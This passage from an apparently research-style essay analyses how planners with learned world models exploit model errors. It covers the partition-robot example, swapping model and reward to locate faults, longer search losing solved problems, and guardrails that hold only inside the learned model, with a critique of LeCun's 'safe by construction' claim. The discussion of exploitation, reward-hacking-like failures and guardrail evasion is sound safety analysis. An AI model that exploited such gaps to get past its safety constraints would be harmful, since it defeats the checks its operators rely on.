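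In one experiment, an artificial user in a simulated grid world had badly mistaken beliefs. A standard method for inferring rewards, which assumes that the user's beliefs are correct, failed to learn what the user wanted. When the researchers estimated the user's beliefs first and then supplied them to the same method, it inferred the reward accurately. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

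Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The beliefs that best explained their actions corresponded to a slower game. The software used these beliefs to guess where each player was trying to go, then chose actions that would actually get them there. With this help, players landed successfully more often, and their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This evidence is indirect because nobody could check what the players believed.

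A reward swap meets the method's main requirement, because engineers know every reward they give the planner. In the partition example, a robot that prefers the glass to a six-step corridor must believe the glass has more than a 0.81 chance of being passable. If it prefers a four-step corridor to the glass, it must believe that chance is below 1. But these bounds hold only if we assume that the engineers' reward is the robot's goal. Without that assumption, the same choices also fit the robot that earns 0.81 for reaching the glass.

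### Exchanging the model and the reward

The robot's model and reward function are separate pieces of code, so engineers don't have to infer its beliefs from its choices. They can run the same search with either the learned model or a perfect simulator, under each of the two rewards, and compare the results. The last column shows the true return for reaching bay B, which is what the engineers now care about.

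| World model | Reward in the planner | Chosen plan | Glass breaks? | True return for bay B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Old (bay A) | Direct route to A | No | 0 |
| Simulator | Old (bay A) | Direct route to A | No | 0 |
| Learned | New (bay B) | Through the partition | Yes | 0 |
| Simulator | New (bay B) | Along the corridor | No | 0.35 |

The glass breaks only when the robot combines the learned model with the new reward. Replacing the model or restoring the old reward prevents the crash, so both the false belief and the reward swap are causes. But restoring the old reward sends the robot to the wrong bay. Replacing the model is the only single change that gets it to bay B, so the fault is in the model. The comparison should therefore cover whether the robot does what its engineers want, as well as whether the damage stops.

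The same comparison works for the robot whose model confuses bay B with bay C. Its behavior suggests it wants to go to C, but with a perfect simulator it would drive to B under the same reward. Someone who defines goals by behavior could reply that the new model has changed the robot's goal. The comparison can't refute that definition, but it shows the engineers what to repair. It also involves only parts the robot has, whereas *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* constructs rewards the robot doesn't have to recast false beliefs as reward hacking.

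Similar tasks can give opposite results. Correcting the model fixed most of the failures that Tian and colleagues found on Wall, but *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* fixed nearly all of the failures on DotWall with a new way of scoring predicted states.

Sometimes either exchange helps. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studied planning in TwoRoom with goals 100 steps away. As on DotWall, the planner minimized distance to the goal in the model's internal representation. This distance stopped rising at about 80 units of true distance and began to fall beyond about 120, so the planner could improve its score by moving away from the goal. It solved 13 of 50 problems, and in 26 of its 37 failures it finished farther from the goal than it started. When Singh kept the model but replaced this distance with a learned estimate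 of the number of steps remaining, the planner solved 49.

Another released model solved 40 of the 50 problems with the original distance formula, even though its error in predicting the next step was about seven times as large. Distances in its representation tracked true distances better. The models also differed in other ways, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that the boundary between model and reward can be unclear, because the distance formula is part of the planner's objective and its result depends on the world model's representation.

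### When neither exchange is enough

The search can also be at fault. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, examined failed plans on tasks for which they already had a working solution. They called the result a search failure if that solution scored better under the planner's cost function than every plan the planner had tried, and a scoring failure if one of the tried plans scored better.

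On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, most failures came from how plans were scored. To find out why, Jia and colleagues applied the same cost function to real and predicted outcomes and measured how well it separated successful plans from failed ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.94 on real outcomes but only 0.54 on predicted ones, so the problem was the predictions, not the cost function. In one example, the model predicted that the arm would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

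On Push-T, a block-pushing task, most failures came from the search. The cost function rated the known solution above the plan the search returned in 29 of 34 failures with one world model and in 23 of 28 with another. Neither the model nor the cost function needed replacing in those cases, because together they already ranked a working plan higher.

The faulty part can also change when only the goal changes. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal on Push-T, half of one model's failures became scoring failures. They also attributed 19 of 25 failures on Wall to the search, whereas Tian and colleagues had traced most failures in their Wall experiments to a model error. A diagnosis for one planner and one set of goals may therefore not apply to other planners or goals.

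Learned values can complicate the comparison further. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from recorded data and short imagined runs. When they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and kept everything else the same, existing methods failed completely in most environments.

The problem was how these agents estimate the value of the last state in each imagined run. Some states can appear only at the end of a run, so training uses their estimated values but never corrects them. The agents then learn to seek out the states with the most inflated estimates. Rewards in the imagined runs stayed below 10, but they would need to reach about 100 million to explain the values the agents had learned. Earlier methods had partly hidden the problem by penalizing uncertain predictions, but these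 penalties disappear when the model is perfect.

Anyone who asked only whether a better model helped would have wrongly blamed the reward. The comparison is clear for the partition robot because the robot has a hand-written reward, no learned values, and a search that finds the best plan its model allows. If a planner still fails with a perfect simulator and the intended reward, engineers need to look for a fault elsewhere.

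### Replacing only a few imagined steps

Replacing the whole model shows that something in it is wrong, but not where. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, replaced individual steps instead. They used released world models of Atari games to generate imagined runs of 60 steps, and for each one they recorded a real run with the same starting situation and actions. They then applied a detector to each pair of consecutive frames to identify whether the player had earned or lost a reward and whether the game had ended.

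The detector had no memory, so when Liu and Tang replaced one imagined pair of frames with the real pair, its reading changed only at that step. They made this replacement at the steps around real events (rewards and game endings) and measured how much of the error in the imagined return disappeared. For comparison, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen steps.

Across 44 reliable combinations of model and data, replacing the steps around events removed a median of 70% of the error, compared with 17% for random steps. Replacing the event steps removed more of the error than replacing random steps in 39 of the 44. In the game Freeway, replacing an average of 2.8 steps out of 60 removed 69% of the error for a model called DIAMOND. Replacing every frame removed 86%, so some of the error came from elsewhere, such as misreadings by the detector.

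The faulty steps didn't look worse than the others. The median ratio of pixel error at events to pixel error elsewhere was 0.85, and replacing the frames with the largest pixel errors removed only 15% of the error in the return. Most of the missing events never happened in the imagined game, rather than happening slightly early or late. In Freeway, a simpler model reproduced 9% of reward events at the right time and only 15% within eight steps of it.

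These results could have been an artifact of the detector, so Liu and Tang repeated the analysis with the models' own reward predictors. In all 25 cases where these predictors were reliable on real frames, replacing event steps again did better than replacing random ones, by a median of 46 percentage points. But switching from the detector to a model's own predictor sometimes changed the diagnosis. In Boxing, DIAMOND's imagined return averaged 6.67, while the true figure was 2.31. Most of this error came from steps away from real events when measured with the detector, but from the events themselves when measured with DIAMOND's own reward predictor.

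An error in the return affects planning only if it changes which plan ranks highest. Liu and Tang therefore ranked eight plans from each of 150 game states. Replacing the event steps improved the rankings for all seven models that passed the reliability checks, and the median loss from choosing the top-ranked plan fell from 0.565 to 0.141 on a normalized scale. Replacing random steps barely improved the rankings.

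In the partition example, replacing the one imagined step through the glass lowers the imagined return of the short route from 0.59 to 0, while replacing any earlier step changes nothing. Liu and Tang didn't test reward swaps, but their results suggest why a swap can expose old errors. The steps that matter are mostly those where the agent earns a reward, and a new reward can move those steps to a part of the world that the model predicts badly.

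### A correct reward applied to an impossible state

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) describes a reward function that is correct in every real state but still makes planning fail. This case is harder than the earlier ones, where the reward function was either right or wrong. In the game Shooter, a ship fires at three targets. Each shot gives a reward of −1, a hit gives 10, and a hit on the bullseye gives 20. The explosion on the screen shows how much reward the player received.

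The world model predicts each pixel from a small area around it in the previous frame. In one version of the experiment, this area was too small to predict explosions correctly, so the model produced malformed ones that could never appear in the game. The hand-written reward function checked for real explosions, so it gave no reward for the malformed ones. The planner's predictions therefore included the penalty for firing but not the reward for hitting a target.

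A reward function could give a malformed explosion any value and still be perfectly accurate in the real game, so it isn't obvious what the explosion should be worth. Talvitie suggests that 20 would be the most useful value if the model produces this image after a bullseye hit, but another flawed model might produce the same image for a different reason.

Talvitie's solution was to run the model and the real game side by side with the same actions, and to train the reward function to give each model state the reward that the real game gave at that step. Planning with the hand-written reward failed, even when the model had been trained to recover from its own mistakes. With such a model, planning also did poorly using a reward function trained only on real states, but using one trained on the model's states, it did about as well as planning with a perfect model.

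Talvitie also proved a bound that explains this result. It applies when the environment is deterministic and the planner evaluates each first action by following it with actions chosen without looking at the state. If s is the real state at step t, z is the model's state and a is the action, then

average value error ≤ Σ γ^(t−1) E|R(s, a) − R̂(z, a)|

Here R is the true reward, R̂ is the planner's reward function, E is an average over runs, and the sum covers the steps the planner looks ahead. Talvitie calls the right-hand side "hallucinated reward error". It has no separate term for errors in the predicted states, because a wrong state does no harm if it receives the right reward. In Shooter, a malformed bullseye hit adds an error of 20 before discounting if R̂ gives it 0, and none if R̂ gives it 20.

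In this case, swapping out the model or the reward function no longer shows which one is at fault. The hand-written reward would work with an accurate model, and the flawed model works with a different reward function, so the fault lies in the combination. Talvitie describes learning the model and the reward function as "inherently entangled" when no available model can be fully accurate.

Fixing a failure by changing the reward is evidence of a wrong goal only if the new reward ranks real outcomes differently. For example, we could write a reward function that treats malformed explosions as hits but otherwise matches the original. Malformed explosions can't happen in the real game, so the two functions would represent the same goal there. Only the new one would work with the flawed model, but its success wouldn't show that the original goal was wrong.

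The original partition robot doesn't have this problem. Its model predicts that the robot will be parked at bay B, which is a possible state, and any reward function that correctly describes what the engineers want must reward that state. The failures Tian and colleagues found on Wall are similar, because the predicted final states nearly always looked realistic. Their best score from the predictions alone separated failed plans from successful ones at only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. In such cases, correcting how the planner scores final states can't replace correcting the model.

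But a robot with a different model might predict a blend of two outcomes, with a faint image of itself at bay B and another at the broken glass. The instruction "1 at bay B" doesn't determine what this blend is worth. If the engineers trained the reward function to assign the blend 0, the robot would take the corridor, even though its model would still be wrong about the glass.

Singh found the same difficulty in a recent world model. The learned estimate of remaining steps had an average error of 10.4 when both states were real and 18.0 when one was imagined. Training on both kinds of state reduced these errors to 7.4 and 8.2, but the planner still solved only 17 of 50 problems with this estimate, compared with 35 using a simpler objective based on position. Learned values may have a similar weakness. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*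 (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani, 2020) presents evidence that agents can learn misleading values for real states when they base them on the values of simulated ones.

Fitting the reward function to a flawed model also makes a reward swap much less convenient. The engineers would need to collect real outcomes for each new reward and repeat the training whenever they changed the model. For the robot with the blended prediction, those outcomes would have to include at least one collision with the glass, unless the engineers had an accurate simulator.

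## Whether more planning makes the failure worse

Whether a failure is classed as a capability failure or a goal failure matters for safety because the two are supposed to differ in how bad they can get. Langosco and colleagues write that capability failures risk only "accidents due to incompetence", whereas an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can reach "arbitrarily bad states". If so, making an agent more capable should make a capability failure milder and a goal failure worse.

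A planner has two capabilities, prediction and search, that can improve separately. Better prediction fixes the partition robot, as we would expect if the crash were a capability failure, but better search can cause the crash. A planner that considered only the corridor would get the robot to bay B. A more thorough planner also finds the route through the glass and chooses it. Once the planner has found this overrated route, further search changes nothing, and the robot never loses more than the 0.35 it would have earned.

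### Problems solved and then lost

Tian and colleagues looked for this effect by executing the planner's current plan after every round of search, not just the last. On the Wall task, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. Over the standard 30 rounds, the predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, which applies the same formula to the position the agent actually reached, began to rise after round 11.

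The declines on Cube (from 68% to 64%) and TwoRoom (from 80% to 77%) were much smaller. But these net figures partly hide the effect, because a search can solve new problems while losing solutions it had found earlier. Tian and colleagues therefore counted the problems solved at some round, and the share of those that the final plan failed to solve, for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a planner that also samples action sequences in rounds but gives the better ones more weight when it averages them.

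| World model and task | Planner | Solved at some round | Failed by the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 52% |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 32% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 17% |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 14% |
| LeWM, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 178 | 8% |
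| LeWM, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 165 | 7% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 48 | 6% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0% |
| DINO-WM, maze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. A long search is therefore not harmful in itself. The worst results come from Wall with DINO-WM, the model that learned from mislabeled positions. After Tian and colleagues retrained it on positions read from the images, the cross-entropy planner lost only 3% of its solved problems over the same 30 rounds of search, and its final success rate was 85%.

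Adding candidates per round didn't have the same effect as adding rounds. Success on Wall was 39% with 300 candidates per round and 45% with 900, which is not a significant difference. This fits the selection effect, which grows very slowly with the number of plans but can build up from round to round.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found a similar divergence with a planner that doesn't sample in rounds. It starts from random actions and adjusts them in whatever direction lowers the predicted cost fastest. If ε is the amount by which the model underestimates the cost C of a plan, that direction is

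−∇C_predicted = −∇C_true + ∇ε

Each adjustment therefore partly improves the plan and partly increases the model's error. In a maze task, the first ten adjustments reduced the true error, measured as the result's distance from the current subgoal, from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 adjustments it was 23.4, so the extra search was mostly wasted rather than harmful. The gap between true and predicted error nearly doubled over the search, from 8.6 to 16.7.

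The same experiment suggests why the model can't correct the planner's mistakes. Liu and colleagues took eight plans, each produced by a long search, executed all of them from the same state, and checked whether the model could pick the best. Over 300 states, it picked the best plan 12% of the time, about the 12.5% expected by chance. Among eight recorded action sequences from the training data, it picked the best 27% of the time. The model could therefore compare ordinary plans better than chance, but not plans that its own errors had helped to select. When it chose among 100 plans from a network trained to propose routes to the goal, without adjusting them further, the true error was 20.2, lower than with any amount of adjustment they tested.

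A smaller experiment points the same way, though it is weak evidence. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) varied the number of updates in a single planning decision across 16 Push-T cases (eight scenes, each with two world models). The agent solved nine cases with four updates, eight cases with eight updates and seven cases with twelve. Extra updates never turned a failure into a success, but both losses came from the same scene. In that scene, twelve updates lowered the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 with one model and from 21.7 to 7.5 with the other, and both attempts failed.

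### Looking further ahead

Planning more can also mean predicting more steps into the future. The safe horizon suggests that this needs a much more accurate model, and a controlled experiment supports that. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) gave a planner a perfect model of a small grid world and then added random noise to its predictions. Noise in details irrelevant to the task did no harm at any depth. Noise in the positions of the agent and the key did more damage when the planner searched four steps ahead than when it searched one or two. A four-step search also compares 256 action sequences, rather than the four in a one-step search, so some of the damage may come from choosing among more plans.

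Robot-arm tasks gave the opposite result. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested a planner on 16 tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. When it replanned after every step, it succeeded in 30% of episodes when it predicted five steps ahead and in 52% when it predicted thirty. The longer predictions must have accumulated more error, but they reached far enough to show whether a plan got to the goal.

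Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the real simulator, which makes no errors, and kept the planner's five-step limit. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty, so the world model wasn't the main problem with short predictions. A planner whose predictions stop short of the goal has to rely on a score for getting closer, and that score can be misleading even when every prediction is right. A longer horizon can therefore fix this failure while making another more likely.

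### Checking a plan against its own prediction

A planner could discard adversarial plans if the model's predictions could be used to identify them. Tian and colleagues tested several warning signs and scored each by how well it separated failed plans from successful ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance between the predicted final state and the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of the other scores based on predictions reached 0.63 on Cube. We should expect such weak separation if the search has already selected plans whose predicted outcomes look right.

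The planned actions were slightly more informative on Wall, where many were larger than any in the training data, and a score based on this reached 0.63. Forbidding such actions raised success on Wall from 39% to 52% but slightly lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. Limits on individual actions cannot rule out the Cube failures, because most of those failures came from combinations of ordinary actions.

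The most effective remedy was to penalize plans whose actions don't match the ones a small network estimates from the predicted states. Tian and colleagues call this the round-trip check.

The world models in these experiments predict one state for every five actions, which complicates the comparison. A step left followed by a step right ends in the same place as the reverse, so the two states can't reveal the individual actions. They can reveal the sum. On TwoRoom, a network that estimated the sum explained 96% of its variation, whereas one that estimated the separate actions did no better than guessing their average. The check therefore uses the sum:

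r = average of ‖estimated sum − planned sum‖² over the plan

adjusted cost = predicted cost + λr

The weight λ keeps the penalty comparable in scale to the predicted cost. The planner will prefer a good plan to an adversarial one if λ times the difference in their r values exceeds the adversarial plan's false advantage in predicted cost. The penalty only has to be larger for bad plans most of the time.

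The check works on Wall because the mislabeled positions led the planner to choose oversized actions, which the predicted states don't support. It raised success there from 39% to 76% without corrected labels or a retrained world model. The table gives the share of problems solved without replanning.

| World model and task | Planner | Planner alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 39% | 76% |
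| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 24% | 55% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 64% | 79% |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 37% | 41% |
| DINO-WM, maze | Cross-entropy | 100% | 92% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 67% | 52% |

The planners in the last two rows rarely lost a solved problem, and Tian and colleagues advise leaving them unchanged. The check also doesn't remove the effect of longer search. When they doubled the search on Wall to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, although it rose slightly on Cube.

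The check probably wouldn't help the partition robot. The robot plans to drive forward, and its model predicts that it will move forward through the glass. The check catches predictions that don't fit the actions. A network that has learned how the robot moves in open space wouldn't flag this one, because driving forward normally does move the robot forward, even though here the glass would block it.

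### Pessimism and uncertainty

Older remedies try to make the planner cautious wherever its model may be wrong. They come mainly from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't test its predictions. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, estimate how uncertain the model is and reduce the reward for actions in uncertain regions. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train a group of models separately on the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions differ, because at least some of the models must be wrong where they disagree.

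But they can also agree on a mistake. If five models of the loading bays had all learned that glass looks like open space, they would all send the robot through the partition. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, cite several earlier papers that found uncertainty estimates from neural networks unreliable, and propose a form of pessimism that doesn't need them. Their method looks for the policy π that does best under the worst plausible model:

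maximize over π the minimum over T′ of J_T′(π)

A transition model T′ is plausible if it stays close to the best-fitting model on the recorded data. Outside that data it can predict anything, so in the worst case unrecorded actions turn out badly. In practice, Rigter and colleagues alternate between improving the policy and changing the model to lower that policy's predicted value. Under their assumptions, the true environment is among the plausible models with high probability, and when it is, the policy's worst-case value can't exceed its true value.

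This kind of pessimism would help the partition robot if it had records of the corridor but none of the glass. If it had records of neither, it would be pessimistic about both routes. The method also implies a problem with reward swaps, which Rigter and colleagues don't discuss. The training makes the model pessimistic about the policy for the current reward, so a model trained against routes to bay A needn't be pessimistic about the glass. Engineers who swapped the reward would have to repeat the training.

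Ensembles help in some cases. On Wall, Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five models and raised success from 39% to 61%, still well below the round-trip check. But model uncertainty can be a misleading guide to collision risk. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot navigating past fixed and moving obstacles with a limited view of its surroundings. The robot crashed in 26% of episodes without any penalty for risk, and in 34% with a strong penalty on model uncertainty.

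The penalty steered the robot towards places where its movements were easy to predict, which weren't necessarily far from obstacles. Uncertainty separated collision states from safe ones with a score of only 0.60. Wang then kept the same model and planner but based the penalty on other quantities. The crash rate fell to 14% with a network trained on past collisions, to 11% with an estimate of the time until a collision, and to 1% with the distance to the nearest obstacle. The last result isn't surprising, because a collision happens when that distance reaches zero. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better when the robot can observe everything relevant and the dynamics are smooth.

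Uncertainty estimates can also be well calibrated on average but wrong for the plans that a planner selects, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Towards Safe World Models*. They separate two faults that look the same from outside. The fault is in prediction if the model is confident and wrong, and in planning if the planner ignores a correct warning from the model. By this rule, the partition robot's fault is mostly in prediction, since its model gave only a 0.1 chance that the glass would stop it.

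### Training the model where the planner goes

Engineers can also try to remove the model's errors before the planner finds them. Besides running the planner's own proposals in a simulator, Parthasarathy and colleagues tried adversarial training. They changed each recorded state and action slightly, in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained the model to still predict the recorded outcome. This was meant to stop tiny changes in a plan from causing large, unjustified changes in its predicted result.

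Adversarial training helped a gradient-based planner most. Without replanning, its success rate rose from 54% to 82% on Push-T and from 24% to 70% in a maze. The cross-entropy planner improved from 78% to 94% on Push-T but fell from 90% to 88% in the maze. Its success rate on Wall was 30% after adversarial training, about the same as the 32% that Parthasarathy and colleagues measured before it, though the original developers had reported 74%. All of these tests were in simulation. The adversarial changes are also small by design, so the model doesn't learn about a partition if none of its records come near it.

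Learning from actual failures helps more. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* describes a robot arm whose planner relied on impossible grasps. The LeWM model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even when the gripper missed it, an error that better search couldn't correct. After the researchers collected the planner's attempts and retrained both the model and the planner, success on the harder goals rose from 83% to 89% with LeWM and from 67% to 85% with another model, PLDM. They say it is still unclear when the exploitation will return. The method also needs the failures to happen first, which is harmless in a simulator but would require the partition robot to break some glass.

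### Lost reward and broken glass

Most of this evidence makes exploitation look worse than it would be in normal use, because the agent carries out a whole plan without observing the results along the way. The standard procedure for DINO-WM on Wall stops each search after ten rounds, before the decline begins, and lets the agent plan again from wherever it ends up. Tian and colleagues found that two such plans solved 88% of the problems, and that the round-trip check raised this only to 89%. On Cube, where replanning alone reached 70%, the check still added 11 points. Alrasheed and colleagues found that feedback helped much more when the planner's predictions reached as far as its goal, raising success from 36% to 52% with thirty-step predictions but only from 23% to 30% with five-step ones.

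Replanning works in these tasks because a failed plan usually achieves nothing. The agent stops on the wrong side of a wall, or the cube lands in the wrong place, and the next attempt starts from there. But the benchmarks record only whether the agent reached its goal, so their scores would be the same if failures did damage. The partition robot's reward doesn't measure damage either. Its true return is 0 whether it breaks the glass or never leaves its starting point. A fall in success from 56% to 39% is evidence of lost reward, but it doesn't show whether longer search makes a planner more dangerous.

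To measure harm, an experiment has to include something that can go wrong besides missing the goal. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, simulated a robot that collects goals among hazards, and each episode ended when the robot first touched a hazard. The planner had a guardrail, a constraint that rules out unsafe outcomes. A learned network estimated the distance to the nearest hazard, and a plan was acceptable only if the robot kept a safety margin and didn't approach the hazard too quickly.

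Younger compared two planners that only sample plans with one that also refines a sampled plan mathematically. In the main comparison, the refined plans caused slightly fewer contacts, in 21% of episodes against 25%, a difference that could be chance. They should have caused more if stronger optimization mainly found gaps in the guardrail. For all the planners, between 93% and 98% of contacts followed a plan that the model had predicted would break the guardrail. Those contacts happened because the planner failed to find a plan that the model rated as safe and there was no backup controller to take over, not because the model wrongly rated a plan as safe.

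This is fairly good evidence against the idea that planners inevitably defeat their own guardrails, but the conditions were favorable. The robot could sense its distance to hazards, and its training data included contacts with them. The result also depended on the safety margin. With no margin, 97% of the refined plans on the easier task satisfied the guardrail, but 57% of episodes ended in contact with a hazard. A half-meter margin reduced this to 7% but also eliminated much of the reward.

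Wang, Fan and Huang's grid world comes closer to a reward swap. In its first task, the agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal, and a colored marker is irrelevant. In the second, the marker's color determines which of two cells is the goal and which is a hazard that ends the episode with a reward of −1. An agent whose model predicted the color with added noise solved 97% of episodes in the first task and 82% in the second. When equally large noise affected another, irrelevant detail instead, the agent solved 97% in both. In one illustrated run, the noisy color model leads the agent straight into the hazard. Because the researchers added the noise deliberately, the experiment doesn't measure how often learned models have such errors, but it does show that a harmless error can become harmful when only the task changes.

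Exploitation shares one dangerous feature with the goal failures that Langosco and colleagues describe, because in both the agent's competence carries it to the bad outcome. The partition robot steers accurately to the glass, and a clumsier robot might never get there. But the robot's search favors overrated plans rather than damage as such, and many of those plans fail harmlessly. An agent whose goal was to break glass would look for more of it, whereas this robot breaks only the glass that lies on an overrated route.

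That is less reassuring if overrated routes tend to be hazardous. Careful operators avoid collisions, so their records contain few, and a model trained on those records has little chance to learn what a collision does. Its worst errors may then be concentrated where mistakes do the most harm. With a frozen model, the robot would also crash on every trip to bay B. Few of the studies reviewed in *Towards Safe World Models* measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the riskiness of the plans that a planner selects from its predictions.

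## What an explicit reward settles about inner alignment

AI researcher Yann LeCun wants to build advanced AI around planners with learned world models. He argues that such systems can be safe by design, because people would give them explicit objectives and the systems could do nothing but pursue them. Explicit objectives may not fully solve inner alignment, though, because the planner would still rely on its world model's predictions to pursue them, and those predictions can be false.

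### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun described the design in *World Models: Enabling the Next AI Revolution*, a lecture at Brown University in April 2026. The system represents the current state of the world, and a world model predicts the results of possible actions. The planner searches for actions that accomplish a task objective, while "guardrail objectives" implement safety constraints. In the lecture's diagrams, the guardrail costs apply to the states that the world model predicts. AMI Labs, the company LeCun chairs, also intends its systems to plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". It calls these systems "controllable and safe" and wants to use them in fields including robotics, healthcare and industrial process control.

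Earlier statements went further. In slides, LeCun (2023) defined guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", and LeCun (2024) called for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a February 2025 talk in which LeCun used almost the same words and added that developers make language models safe by fine-tuning them.

The fullest explanation is in *Steering the future of AI* (2025), Digital Watch's transcript of a public interview with LeCun. LeCun said a prompt is a weak way to specify an objective because its effect depends entirely on how the language model was trained. In the proposed design, he said, "the system can do nothing else but accomplish this objective", within guardrails that it must obey "by construction". He conceded that designing objectives and guardrails that prevent dangerous behavior is "not a solved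 problem", but thought it feasible and compared it to the decades of work that made jet engines reliable. The interviewer objected that regulators check aircraft far more closely than AI, and LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving assistance also needs testing and official approval.

LeCun claims that if people choose the objective and guardrails well, the architecture will make the system follow them. He doesn't claim that a planner would be safe with any objective. His position leaves outer alignment open and treats inner alignment as largely solved, though he doesn't use those terms.

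### What "by construction" can mean

The promise that a system can only accomplish its objective within its guardrails combines three claims:

1. No learned objective replaces the one that people gave the system.
2. The plan that the system chooses serves the given objective in reality.
3. The plan respects the guardrails in reality.

Under model exploitation, the first claim still holds but the other two fail. The partition robot ranks its plans by the engineers' formula, "1 at bay B, 0 elsewhere", and training never replaced that formula. But its chosen plan gets no reward, because the construction guarantees only that the plan is best under the world model's predictions.

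Guardrails have the same weakness. Suppose the engineers add a penalty of 10 for breaking glass. The model predicts that the robot will either pass through the partition or, with a probability of 0.1, stop in front of it. It never predicts broken glass, so the penalty never affects the score, however large it is.

The penalty could work if the model predicted that the glass would break whenever the robot failed to get through. The glass is three steps away, so a penalty of P would lower the predicted value of the short route by 0.1 × 0.9³ × P, or about 0.073P. Any penalty above about 3.3 would then make the corridor the better choice.

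| Guardrail | Predicted chance of breakage | Predicted value of short route | Chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | Partition |
| Penalty of 10 | 0 | 0.59 | Partition |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | Partition |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.1 | −0.14 | Corridor |
| No-go area around the partition | 0 | Ruled out | Corridor |

The no-go area works even though the model is wrong about glass, because the rule depends only on the robot's position, which the model predicts correctly. Engineers can therefore make guardrails more reliable by basing them on quantities the model predicts well. But they have to know where the hazards are, and if they had known about this partition, they could have corrected the model instead.

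The guardrail Younger tested kept a simulated robot away from hazards using distances the robot could measure. Even so, Younger lists as a limitation that the method enforces safety "in the learned model and not in the environment". The planner labels each step as certified, infeasible or not converged, and Younger suggests using the "infeasible" label to hand control to a backup system. That would help only when the model predicts the danger. The partition robot's model doesn't predict the crash, so even with a guardrail against broken glass, every step of its plan would count as certified.

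The form of a guardrail matters too, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of safe world models. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that the glass will break on each trip to bay B, and one trip in three goes there. A rule that caps the risk of any single trip at 5% would forbid the short route, but a rule that caps the average risk over all trips at 5% would permit it. The predicted average is only 3.3%, although the real average would be 33%.

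Heavy penalties also weaken the safe-horizon guarantee in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, because they widen the range of rewards. With a penalty of 10 and an effective horizon of ten steps, the guarantee rules out reversals above 0.2 only if the model error is at most about 0.0002, down from 0.0023.

Guardrails are still useful. If the partition were a thin pane, a robot with a perfect world model and no penalty would smash through it, because that route takes four steps instead of ten. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping such cases separate, so that nobody blames a missing safety objective on an inaccurate world model or attributes inaccurate predictions to a complete objective. The original robot has both faults. The penalty fixes only the missing objective, and it has no effect until someone also corrects the prediction.

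### Does a planner optimize its reward?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher best known for arguing that trained agents usually don't pursue reward, supports the claim that no learned objective replaces the given one. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) treats reward mainly as something that shapes an agent's behavior during training, not as the agent's goal. In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a policy directly in response to reward. In a later online discussion, Turner said the lesson applies more widely, but conceded that if most of a system's optimization comes from explicit search on an explicit reward, the system does optimize that reward.

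The partition robot fits this description, since Turner's concession is about what the search ranks plans by. But it doesn't fit the essay's definition of a "reward optimizer", which is about what the agent does and requires it to actually get a lot of reward. When the search exploits errors in the world model, the plan it ranks highest can earn little reward.

Turner and another participant disagreed about AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to evaluate unfinished games. Turner denied that AlphaZero optimizes for reward, because much of its optimization comes from the network. The network may have learned to favor something that only correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces. The other participant replied that the network only saves computation, because with enough search the program reaches the end of each game,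 where the real result replaces the network's estimate. Such programs will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because they are rewarded for winning regardless of the margin.

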